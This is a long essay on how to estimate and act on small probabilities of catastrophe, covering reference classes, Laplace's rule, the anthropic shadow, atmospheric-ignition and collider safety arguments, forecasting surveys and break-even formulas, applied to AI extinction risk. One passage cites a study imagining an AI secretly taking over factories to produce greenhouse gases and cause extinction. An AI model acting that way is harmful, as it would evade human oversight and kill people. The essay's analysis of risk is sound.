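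People might build machines more intelligent than themselves and be wiped out by them. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander places this possibility in two classes of events. One is major inventions, of which there have been about a hundred since farming began, and none killed everyone. In the other, an ancestor of modern humans gave rise to a more intelligent species. By his rough count this happened about a dozen times, and each time the older species disappeared. Mammal extinctions are a third class. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil-based estimates as high as 1.8 extinctions a year per million species, or a chance of about 1 in 5,600 per century for a single species.

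| Reference class | What happened | Chance of extinction it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | None killed humanity | About 0 |
| Species with a more intelligent successor | All disappeared | About 100 percent |
| Mammal species over one century | A few died out | About 1 in 5,600 |

A car insurer faces the same problem. A driver may be both young, which suggests many accidents, and a schoolteacher, which suggests few. But the insurer has records of thousands of young schoolteachers and can check how often they crash. Nobody has such records for civilisations that built superintelligent machines.

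Without such records, we have to ask which class shares the features that decide the outcome, as with any analogy. None of the three is a close match. A plough or a printing press can't outwit anyone. The early human species evolved into their successors, or lost out to them, over a very long time, and never designed them. Natural extinctions of mammals are evidence about climate and competition, but not about machines. Alexander uses his two classes to show that each side can always answer the other with a class of its own. He concludes that choosing between them takes as much argument as thinking about the threat in any other way.

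A narrower class can be better if there is a reason to expect its members to be false alarms. One reader of Alexander's blog proposes that most threats promoted by people who stand to gain from them don't materialise. This is plausible because a salesman has a motive to frighten customers whether or not the danger is real. But the class would cover only warnings from people who are selling something, and many of the scientists who warn about AI are not.

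### The guard who always blames the wind

People who think a danger is unlikely can easily stop checking for it. In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a security guard at a pillow shop that burglars almost never visit. Every noise the guard investigates turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking and is still right 99.9 percent of the time. The shop could now replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it, because it pays him to catch the rare robber and he would no longer do so.

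Alexander also imagines a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava, and the others secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". Over a thousand years with one eruption, the rock would be right 99.9 percent of the time. An adviser who predicted the eruption but also raised twenty false alarms would be right only 98 percent of the time, but he could save the island. Successive queens punish false alarms and promote the confident advisers until, after 500 years, only followers of the rock are left. The volcano then erupts and kills everyone.

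Advisers of this kind also make people too confident. Suppose the queen starts out 99.9 percent sure that there will be no eruption. Ten experts then tell her they have checked and found nothing, so she raises her credence to 99.999 percent. If all ten merely repeated the rule that volcanoes rarely erupt, she has counted that evidence twice and should have stayed at 99.9 percent. Before she trusts their agreement, she should ask whether any of them would have said something different if the lava had changed.

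### What a long quiet record proves

How much should 500 quiet years have reassured the queen? With a 1 in 1,000 chance of eruption each year, the volcano had a 61 percent chance of staying quiet for all 500, so the record was unsurprising. Someone who didn't know the yearly chance could have estimated it with the **rule of succession**, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

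(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For an event that has never happened, this comes to 1/(n + 2). After 500 quiet years, the rule gives a 1 in 502 chance of an eruption next year. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, so treating each year as a trial gives a 1 in 200,002 chance of extinction next year.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and alike, and that before the first trial every possible value p of the underlying chance, from 0 to 1, was equally believable. After n trials without the event, the belief in each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p, weighted by that belief, is 1/(n + 2). Someone who starts out believing more strongly in very low values can get a much smaller answer, however long the record is. Equal belief in every value is often unreasonable. It would give any technology that has existed for three years without killing everyone a 1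 in 5 chance of doing so in the fourth, which is far too high for most technologies, such as electric toothbrushes.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid that assumption. They ask which yearly chances of extinction are too high to fit with humanity's survival so far. If the chance is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving for t years is

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. The higher the yearly chance, the luckier humanity must have been.

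| Record of survival | Supposed yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | About 1 in 10 |

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the longer survival record of the whole genus Homo is relevant, the chance is probably below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. These limits cover natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors had to survive those too.

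Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions are even rarer. Supervolcanoes are a partial exception, since by one estimate they erupt every 17,000 years. But the worst eruption of the past 2 million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

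### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the past looks safer than it was because a species can study its history only if it has survived. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of striking each of 200 Earth-like planets, and a species has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. The eruption strikes 100 planets and leaves survivors on 10 of them. Scientists therefore exist on 110 planets, and they find traces of an eruption on only 10. From this evidence they would estimate the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

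The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive a type of disaster, no scientist would find one in their planet's past, however common such disasters were. Ćirković and colleagues call the part of history that survivors can't observe the **anthropic shadow**. It affects estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares when those estimates depend mostly on traces left on Earth. Astronomers can avoid this bias by using evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as the number of asteroids in space today.

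Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the anthropic shadow can't hide a high rate of extinction for long. If extinction were very common, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so unusually fast, so they would look back on a short history. In their example, a species typically dies out within 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to develop, so the species that do develop it take only about 1,000 years on average. Our own history is 200 times as long, at 200,000 years. In their simplest model, in which the ability to do science arrives by chance at a constant rate, the bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of 2.

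Their reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every species that did science would then have a long history, so the length of ours would prove nothing. They find this implausible because the timing seems to have varied widely. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from a single species. The question of timing doesn't arise in the example from *Anthropic Shadow*, because the scientists on its imaginary planets all look back over the same stretch of time.

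### "Don't worry, it can't happen"

None of this helps with dangers that people have created recently. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. In 1940, humanity's 200,000 years of survival were no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Humanity has now lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same formula, if they had a 1 in 35 chance of wiping us out each year, we would still have had about a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long.

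The actual chance is surely much lower, but it may well exceed the natural one. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If a nuclear war had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, his estimate implies that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000.

In 1940, *Scientific American* printed J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which Anders Sandberg discusses in *Don't Worry*. Newspapers had reported that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and blow up New York. Harrington reassured readers by citing a French experiment in which the reaction died out because most of the neutrons released by splitting atoms moved too fast to split others. The French physicists cautioned that this might hold only under the conditions of their experiment,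 a large mass of uranium under water. Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

Engineers soon changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons with a material called a moderator, which made reactors possible, and by building bombs from material that fast neutrons can split. The experiment was sound, but it showed only what happened in that tank. Sandberg argues that such evidence extends to new conditions only if nobody can change the conditions that matter, or if the result varies smoothly enough to predict. He thinks people make Harrington's mistake when they say AI is safe because today's systems are unreliable.

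Harrington's article is a single reassurance chosen because it failed, so it can't show that reassurances usually fail. It is useful because we know exactly where its reasoning went wrong and can look for the same error elsewhere. Anyone who says that a danger has never appeared should be able to explain what keeps it from appearing and whether anyone is trying to change that.

### When nobody knows

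Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of this fallacy. Cowen had argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. He called catastrophe from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that we should go ahead with the technology.

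Alexander shows what is wrong with this by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and the uncertainty would not be comforting. It would be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as studying us, converting us to their religion or buying uranium, and give human extinction a 1 percent chance because it is one item on the list. Anyone could lower that figure to half a percent by thinking of another hundred reasons for a visit.

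A lack of evidence also doesn't make the chance of a catastrophe zero. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, so there was no evidence either way.

Alexander's own rule is to give a statement a probability of 50 percent when we are completely ignorant about it. But this has the same problem as the list. If we give 50 percent each to the aliens coming to kill us, to study us and to trade with us, the total is 150 percent. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. Cowen also had a better argument than the one Alexander attacked. He wrote that destruction is easy to describe, while the ways a society adapts and holds together are hard to imagine, so people get gloomier the longer they argue about the future. This is a reason to distrust some frightening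 arguments, but it would apply to the starship too.

If ignorance isn't reassuring, we should expect to worry most about the dangers we understand least, and Garfinkel argues that this is rational. Suppose someone hears about several threats that could plausibly end humanity, and thinks each has a 10 percent chance of being a major risk. A full investigation of any one of them would then have a 90 percent chance of showing that it isn't. Scientists can investigate some threats well, as they have climate change, using tested models and records of past temperatures. Most of those threats will drop down the person's list of worries. The ones that nobody can investigate will stay at 10 percent and end up at the top.

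Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10 percent chance of always paying out and a 90 percent chance of never paying out. The player never sees what he has won. The first machine has a model number, so he can call the manufacturer, who will probably tell him the machine is worthless. The second has no markings. If the first is worthless, he should play the second, even though it probably never pays out either. In the same way, someone may be right to focus on a poorly understood danger such as AI while expecting to look too worried in hindsight.

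The argument depends on the starting credence. One reader objects that if he took seriously everything that made him think "maybe that could kill us all", he would later reduce about 99 percent of those threats to a 1 percent chance and confirm the rest. His starting credence should therefore be

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. Garfinkel replies that 10 percent is only for the few most plausible threats, and that for something like the collapse of honeybee populations he would start below 1 percent.

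A person who expects to become less worried after an investigation should not worry less yet, because the likely fall in their credence is small and the unlikely rise is large. In Garfinkel's example, investigation has a 90 percent chance of lowering the credence from 10 percent to about 0 and a 10 percent chance of raising it to about 100 percent, so on average it stays at 10 percent. Lowering it is justified only once somebody has investigated and found no cause for worry.

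## How can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

When there are no past cases to count, an investigator can ask whether the laws of nature allow the event. Physicists have done this for several of their own experiments that people feared would destroy the world. They had better theories and more data than anyone has for most speculative dangers, but they still found it hard to say how small the chance was.

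### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started enough of these reactions, they might heat the air around them, cause more fusion there and spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe remembers working on the problem and finding it "incredibly unlikely" that fusion would spread this way.

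Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the calculation in a secret report in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it worked. A fire can spread only if it makes heat faster than it loses heat, so the physicists compared the two rates:

1. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fast fragments, which heat the nuclei around them.
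2. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons.
3. The electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. At every temperature, the air loses energy this way faster than fusion supplies it, so the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately assumed a high rate. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured it with a new accelerator in the early 1950s, years after the first bomb test in July 1945, and found that the true rate was lower. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain on the day of the test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were a little more guarded a year later, because they could not quite exclude some more complicated kind of burning, and they called for further work.

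In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. (Horgan gives it as one in three million.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. The physicists had shown that the air would not burn if they understood it correctly, but had not worked out the chance that they misunderstood it.

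### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many "strange" quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an ordinary nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, and might absorb them and keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

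Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to limit the danger without relying on anybody's theory of how colliders make strangelets. They relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei:

1. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, some of them in collisions as energetic as RHIC's.
2. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, one of them would have consumed the Moon.
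3. However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so a strangelet might fly out at nearly the speed of light and break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly and survive. The Moon's survival might therefore prove nothing about RHIC.
4. Cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on in space, too. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars and would later destroy the stars, in explosions like supernovae.
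5. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years. If strangelets cause at most half as many explosions as that, the chance that a RHIC collision makes a dangerous one is below 1 in 10 billion billion.

RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year. The chance of disaster would therefore be below 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over the ten years that Brookhaven planned to run it.

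This argument also has a gap. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, point out that the limit disappears if strangelets survive for slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second and then decay. A strangelet formed in space would decay long before it reached a star, but one made at RHIC might last long enough to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more gaps, some of them new. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, so they did not think these gaps mattered much. In their view, a dangerous strangelet was already very unlikely, and the gaps did not make one more likely.

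The fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) summarises them. First, according to several theories, a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. Third, if black holes could lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers know to be old.

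### One hundred and twenty deaths

Dar and colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent". Kent thought it was nothing of the kind. A limit of 1 in 50 million rules out a larger risk, but the true risk could be anything below that, including zero. To decide whether the limit is reassuring by itself, Kent asks whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. There were about 6 billion people alive at the time, so the expected number of deaths, meaning the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability, would be

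6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120

Kent argues that Brookhaven would never have received permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. He thinks a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, because people are normally averse to risk. Alvaro de Rújula, who helped set the limit, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

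The limits that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon were sometimes much weaker. On their most cautious assumptions, they could show only that the risk over ten years was below 1 in 100,000, and a risk that high would mean 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of their paper described an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent objected. Dar and colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the yearly risk equalled their limit, we should expect the Earth to be destroyed about once in that time.

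To find an acceptable limit, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the yearly chance of an accident that would kill about five people to 1 in a million. An equally strict rule for an accident that would kill everyone would limit its yearly chance to about 1 in a quadrillion. Counting the future people who would never be born would make the standard about ten million times stricter. Kent admits that these figures leave out the benefits of physics, and some readers will find them much too demanding. But his simpler objection doesn't depend on them. Anyone who says that a limit of 1 in 50 million is enough by itself has to explain why an expected 120 deaths would be acceptable.

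None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent says the risk is precisely zero if current theory is correct, and he deliberately leaves open whether the theoretical case was strong enough without the limits.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of a black-hole disaster. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put it at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, which is about the chance of tossing 133 heads in a row. Even if the physics is excellent, can anyone be that sure of it?

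Ord and colleagues think not. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the calculation is right, and it may be wrong. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, we still think the disaster very unlikely, and give it another 1 in 1,000. The formula gives

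P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Known error rates suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is reasonable. Journals retract only about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical study that Ord and colleagues cite estimates that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 percent of the time, although they have every reason to be careful. The argument in the paper by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

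An estimate can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His arithmetic was fine, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the cosmic-ray argument ignored the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

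The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for illustration and concede that we have very little idea what it should be. Yet the total chance of disaster depends almost entirely on this number. If we replace 1 in 1,000 with 1 in a billion, the total falls back to about 1 in a billion, and it no longer matters whether the argument is flawed.

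One way to defend a low value is to ask what we would believe if nobody had made the argument, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their formula would forbid people to drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reply that we know of no way for a falling pencil to end the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. The direction of the likely errors matters too. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses, so their error meant that the air was safer than they had calculated.

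A further argument also helps, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original one. This is why Ord and colleagues admire how Giddings and Mangano combined their arguments, though they did not think the collider's safety report settled the question. Suppose we would accept 1,000 expected deaths, out of a population of 6.5 billion, and the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. A defender of the collider could reply that physics might be wrong in countless ways, very few of which would cause the collider to destroy the Earth. I find this reply plausible only because physicists can spell it out and let others check it.

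The parent with the torch is in a better position, because even if the biological argument against the monster contained a mistake, they would still have the evidence of an empty floor and no missing children.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the total is still about one in 10 million. The correction raises the estimate only because it starts so low that almost any other number is higher. It barely changes an estimate of 10 percent, so it doesn't justify raising the figures people quote for AI.

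### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster is to divide it into steps and multiply their probabilities. For three steps the rule is

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Jaffe and colleagues reasoned this way, though without numbers. For a strangelet to be dangerous, strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last for a while, a collider must be able to make them, and the lumps must be negatively charged. They thought each condition unlikely, and wrote that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong at once.

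Suppose each condition has a 1 in 100 chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 100 million. But all four judgements draw on the same theory of quarks. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that physicists have misunderstood that theory badly, and that each condition would then be as likely as not. The chance of all four is now at least

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,600. Treating the steps as independent made the danger look more than 60,000 times smaller. Kent warns of the same problem when people combine the theoretical case for RHIC with the limits from cosmic rays, because those limits rest on theory too.

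From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very small probabilities by pointing out how quickly the chance of getting all heads shrinks with each extra coin. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks every strange disaster must have at least a 1 percent chance. But the chance shrinks that fast only because one coin has no effect on the next.

The other common error is to overlook a route to the disaster. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos, where physicists had earlier checked carefully whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air. The designers expected the bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and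 one of the crew died.

A reader of From the New World gives a low probability to each of several AI disasters, such as a system trained towards the wrong goal or a madman who builds a destructive one, and gets a larger number when he adds them up. Ten separate routes with a 1 in 1,000 chance each give about 1 in 100, though if the routes overlap, adding them counts the same disaster twice. He also wonders whether he has good reasons for those small numbers or merely dislikes writing zero.

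An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of doom, finds a similar weakness in a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND concluded that AI could not cause human extinction through nuclear war, because there are too few usable warheads, but might do so by secretly producing huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay questions why an AI could secretly take over enough factories to heat the planet but not enough to make more warheads.

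### Asking people for a number

When nobody can calculate the chance, researchers sometimes ask people to estimate it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It invited specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on ordinary questions about politics and economics. The median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates ended up almost as far apart as they had started.

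Neither group can have a track record on human extinction, and each has a further weakness. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it, so the specialists may have been unusually worried before they began studying it. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or so, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

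The institute also surveyed members of the public, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When others answered in the form "1 in so many", with the odds of some rare events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may account for some of the drop. But most of these people probably had no particular number in mind before they were asked, and someone who thinks in percentages may write 1 or 5 just to say "very unlikely", without considering one in a million.

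This is a good reason to distrust a figure from someone who has thought about the question for thirty seconds, but a weaker reason to distrust one from a specialist or superforecaster who has worked on it for months. Still, specialists and superforecasters differ so much that at least one group must be badly wrong.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

In 2026 several writers argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are only guesses. The technology newsletter Big Technology calls the risk that AI will kill everyone "completely unquantifiable". On this view, when an employee of an AI company puts the risk at 10 percent, the figure only makes a guess about systems that don't exist yet look mathematical. Writers in the Breakthrough Journal are similarly sceptical of talk about "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe. They would rather examine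 particular paths to disaster and the assumptions behind each figure.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers as a model the wartime physicists, who took a terrible possibility seriously, did the physics and found that it couldn't happen. The article also warns that almost any measure can seem justified if it might prevent extinction, although we can infer very little about a disaster's probability from its size. Both points are sound, but the physicists' approach is hard to copy for AI. Bethe could write equations for how nitrogen gains and loses energy, but nobody has equations like that for the behaviour of future machines. Even Bethe had no measurements of the reaction he was worried about.

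*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the critics with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. They had rough judgements, and NASA had to decide whether to launch. When people must choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use the judgements available.

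A decision also implies a judgment about probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose that paying 10 dollars would certainly prevent a loss of 10,000 dollars, and that a man who could easily afford either amount refuses to pay because he thinks the loss is too unlikely. He is acting as if its chance is below 1 in 1,000. He can't avoid this judgment by calling the chance unquantifiable, because he still has to decide whether to pay. He could use a decision rule that doesn't rely on a single probability, but then he would have to defend that rule.

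Big Technology seems to accept part of this, since it says that discounting the fears completely would be unwise, which rules out treating the chance as zero. But the critics are right that having to decide doesn't make a guess more accurate. Deciding also requires much less precision than a figure like 0.38 percent suggests. The man with the 10 dollars needs a reason to think that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, but he doesn't have to choose between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 billion, since either would justify keeping his money.

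## When is it worth acting on a low probability of a very large harm?

For the man with the 10 dollars, 1 in 1,000 is the **break-even probability**, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. His payment would remove the danger completely, but most precautions remove only part of it, so the general formula must also include the share of the danger removed.

Let p be the probability of a loss L, and suppose that a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk.

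1. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL.
2. With it, the person pays C for certain and the probability of the loss falls to (1 − r)p, so the total expected cost is C + (1 − r)pL.
3. The second total is smaller than the first if C is less than rpL.
4. Dividing both sides by rL gives the break-even condition:

p > C / (rL)

The formula assumes that C and L are in the same units and that a loss twice as large is twice as bad. If a fire would bankrupt a family, L should be higher than the price of their house.

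### A smoke alarm

Suppose a smoke alarm costs 40 dollars over ten years, including batteries. A household values preventing a death at 10 million dollars, and the alarm would prevent half of all deaths from fire. The break-even probability is

40 / (0.5 × 10,000,000) = 1/125,000

If home fires kill 2,000 people a year in a country of 100 million households, an average household has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fire death over ten years. That is 25 times the break-even figure, so the household should buy the alarm, even though it will almost certainly never need it.

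These numbers are invented, and some of them matter a lot. Alarms also go off when somebody burns the toast. If the household would pay 200 dollars to avoid ten years of that, the real cost is 240 dollars and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 21,000. If the alarm also prevents only one death in ten, it rises to about 1 in 4,200, and an average household should leave the alarm in the shop. (The calculation ignores burns and damage to the house, which would count in the alarm's favour.)

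### A billion dollars against extinction

The same formula works for a danger to everybody. Suppose a programme costs 1 billion dollars and halves the risk of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. At 2 million dollars a life, the loss is 16 quadrillion dollars, and the break-even probability is

1,000,000,000 / (0.5 × 16,000,000,000,000,000) = 1/8,000,000

A risk of 1 in 8 million means 1,000 expected deaths, as Kent used the term for the collider. The programme prevents 500 of these expected deaths, at a cost of 2 million dollars each.

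This result assumes that the programme works as well as its planners say, that it does no harm, and that its only cost is money with no better use. It also leaves out everyone who might be born later, which makes the programme look less valuable than many people think it is. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 million |
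| Each life is worth 200,000 dollars | 1 in 800,000 |
| The programme removes 1 percent of the risk | 1 in 160,000 |
| The programme costs 100 billion dollars | 1 in 80,000 |
| The programme removes a millionth of the risk | 1 in 16 |

The first three changes together raise the break-even probability to 1 in 160, or about 0.6 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction caused by AI, 0.38 percent, is about 30,000 times the original threshold but below the new one. So two people who both accept that estimate can disagree about whether to spend the money.

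### The reduction in risk

The value of a precaution depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose one programme lowers a risk from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent, and another costs the same and eliminates a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the two disasters are equally bad, the second programme does 100 times as much good, even though the danger it addresses is 1,000 times less likely.

For the same reason, the second billion dollars may do much less good than the first. If the first billion paid for the obvious safeguards, r for the second may be close to zero. A campaigner who wants more money needs to show what the extra money would do.

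The money could also do good elsewhere. Suppose a charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars and could use another billion dollars to save 200,000 people. The extinction programme saves more lives in expectation only if half the risk, multiplied by 8 billion, is above 200,000, so its break-even probability rises to 1 in 20,000. The dollar value of a life no longer matters, because both options are measured in lives saved.

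Some precautions create dangers of their own. A parent who kept a loaded gun by the bed in case of monsters would make the bedroom less safe. A more serious example comes from the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, which cites Ord's argument against research on deflecting asteroids. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks that misuse is the greater risk. If a precaution adds a new probability q of the same loss, it is worthwhile only when

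rp > q + C/L

If the billion-dollar programme had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the disaster, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 3 million. If q is as large as rp, the programme isn't worth running even if it costs nothing.

Programmes to reduce unlikely threats also compete with each other for money. Halving a 1 in a million risk of extinction for a billion dollars easily passes the original test, because it prevents an expected loss of 8 billion dollars. But halving 100,000 such risks would cost 100 trillion dollars, roughly what the world produces in a year. A government would have to start with the programmes that do the most good per dollar, and it would run out of money before reaching many others that are worth more than they cost.

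If a person gives every frightening story a 1 percent chance of coming true, a hundred stories about independent disasters imply a 63 percent chance that at least one will happen. He must either believe that disaster is more likely than not or lower some of his estimates.

### Looking before moving house

When a full precaution costs too much, it may still be sensible to find out more. Suppose a family lives where venomous snakes sometimes get indoors, and they think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one is under their child's bed. A bite would be as bad as losing a million dollars. For simplicity, assume that a snake will certainly bite the child if it stays there.

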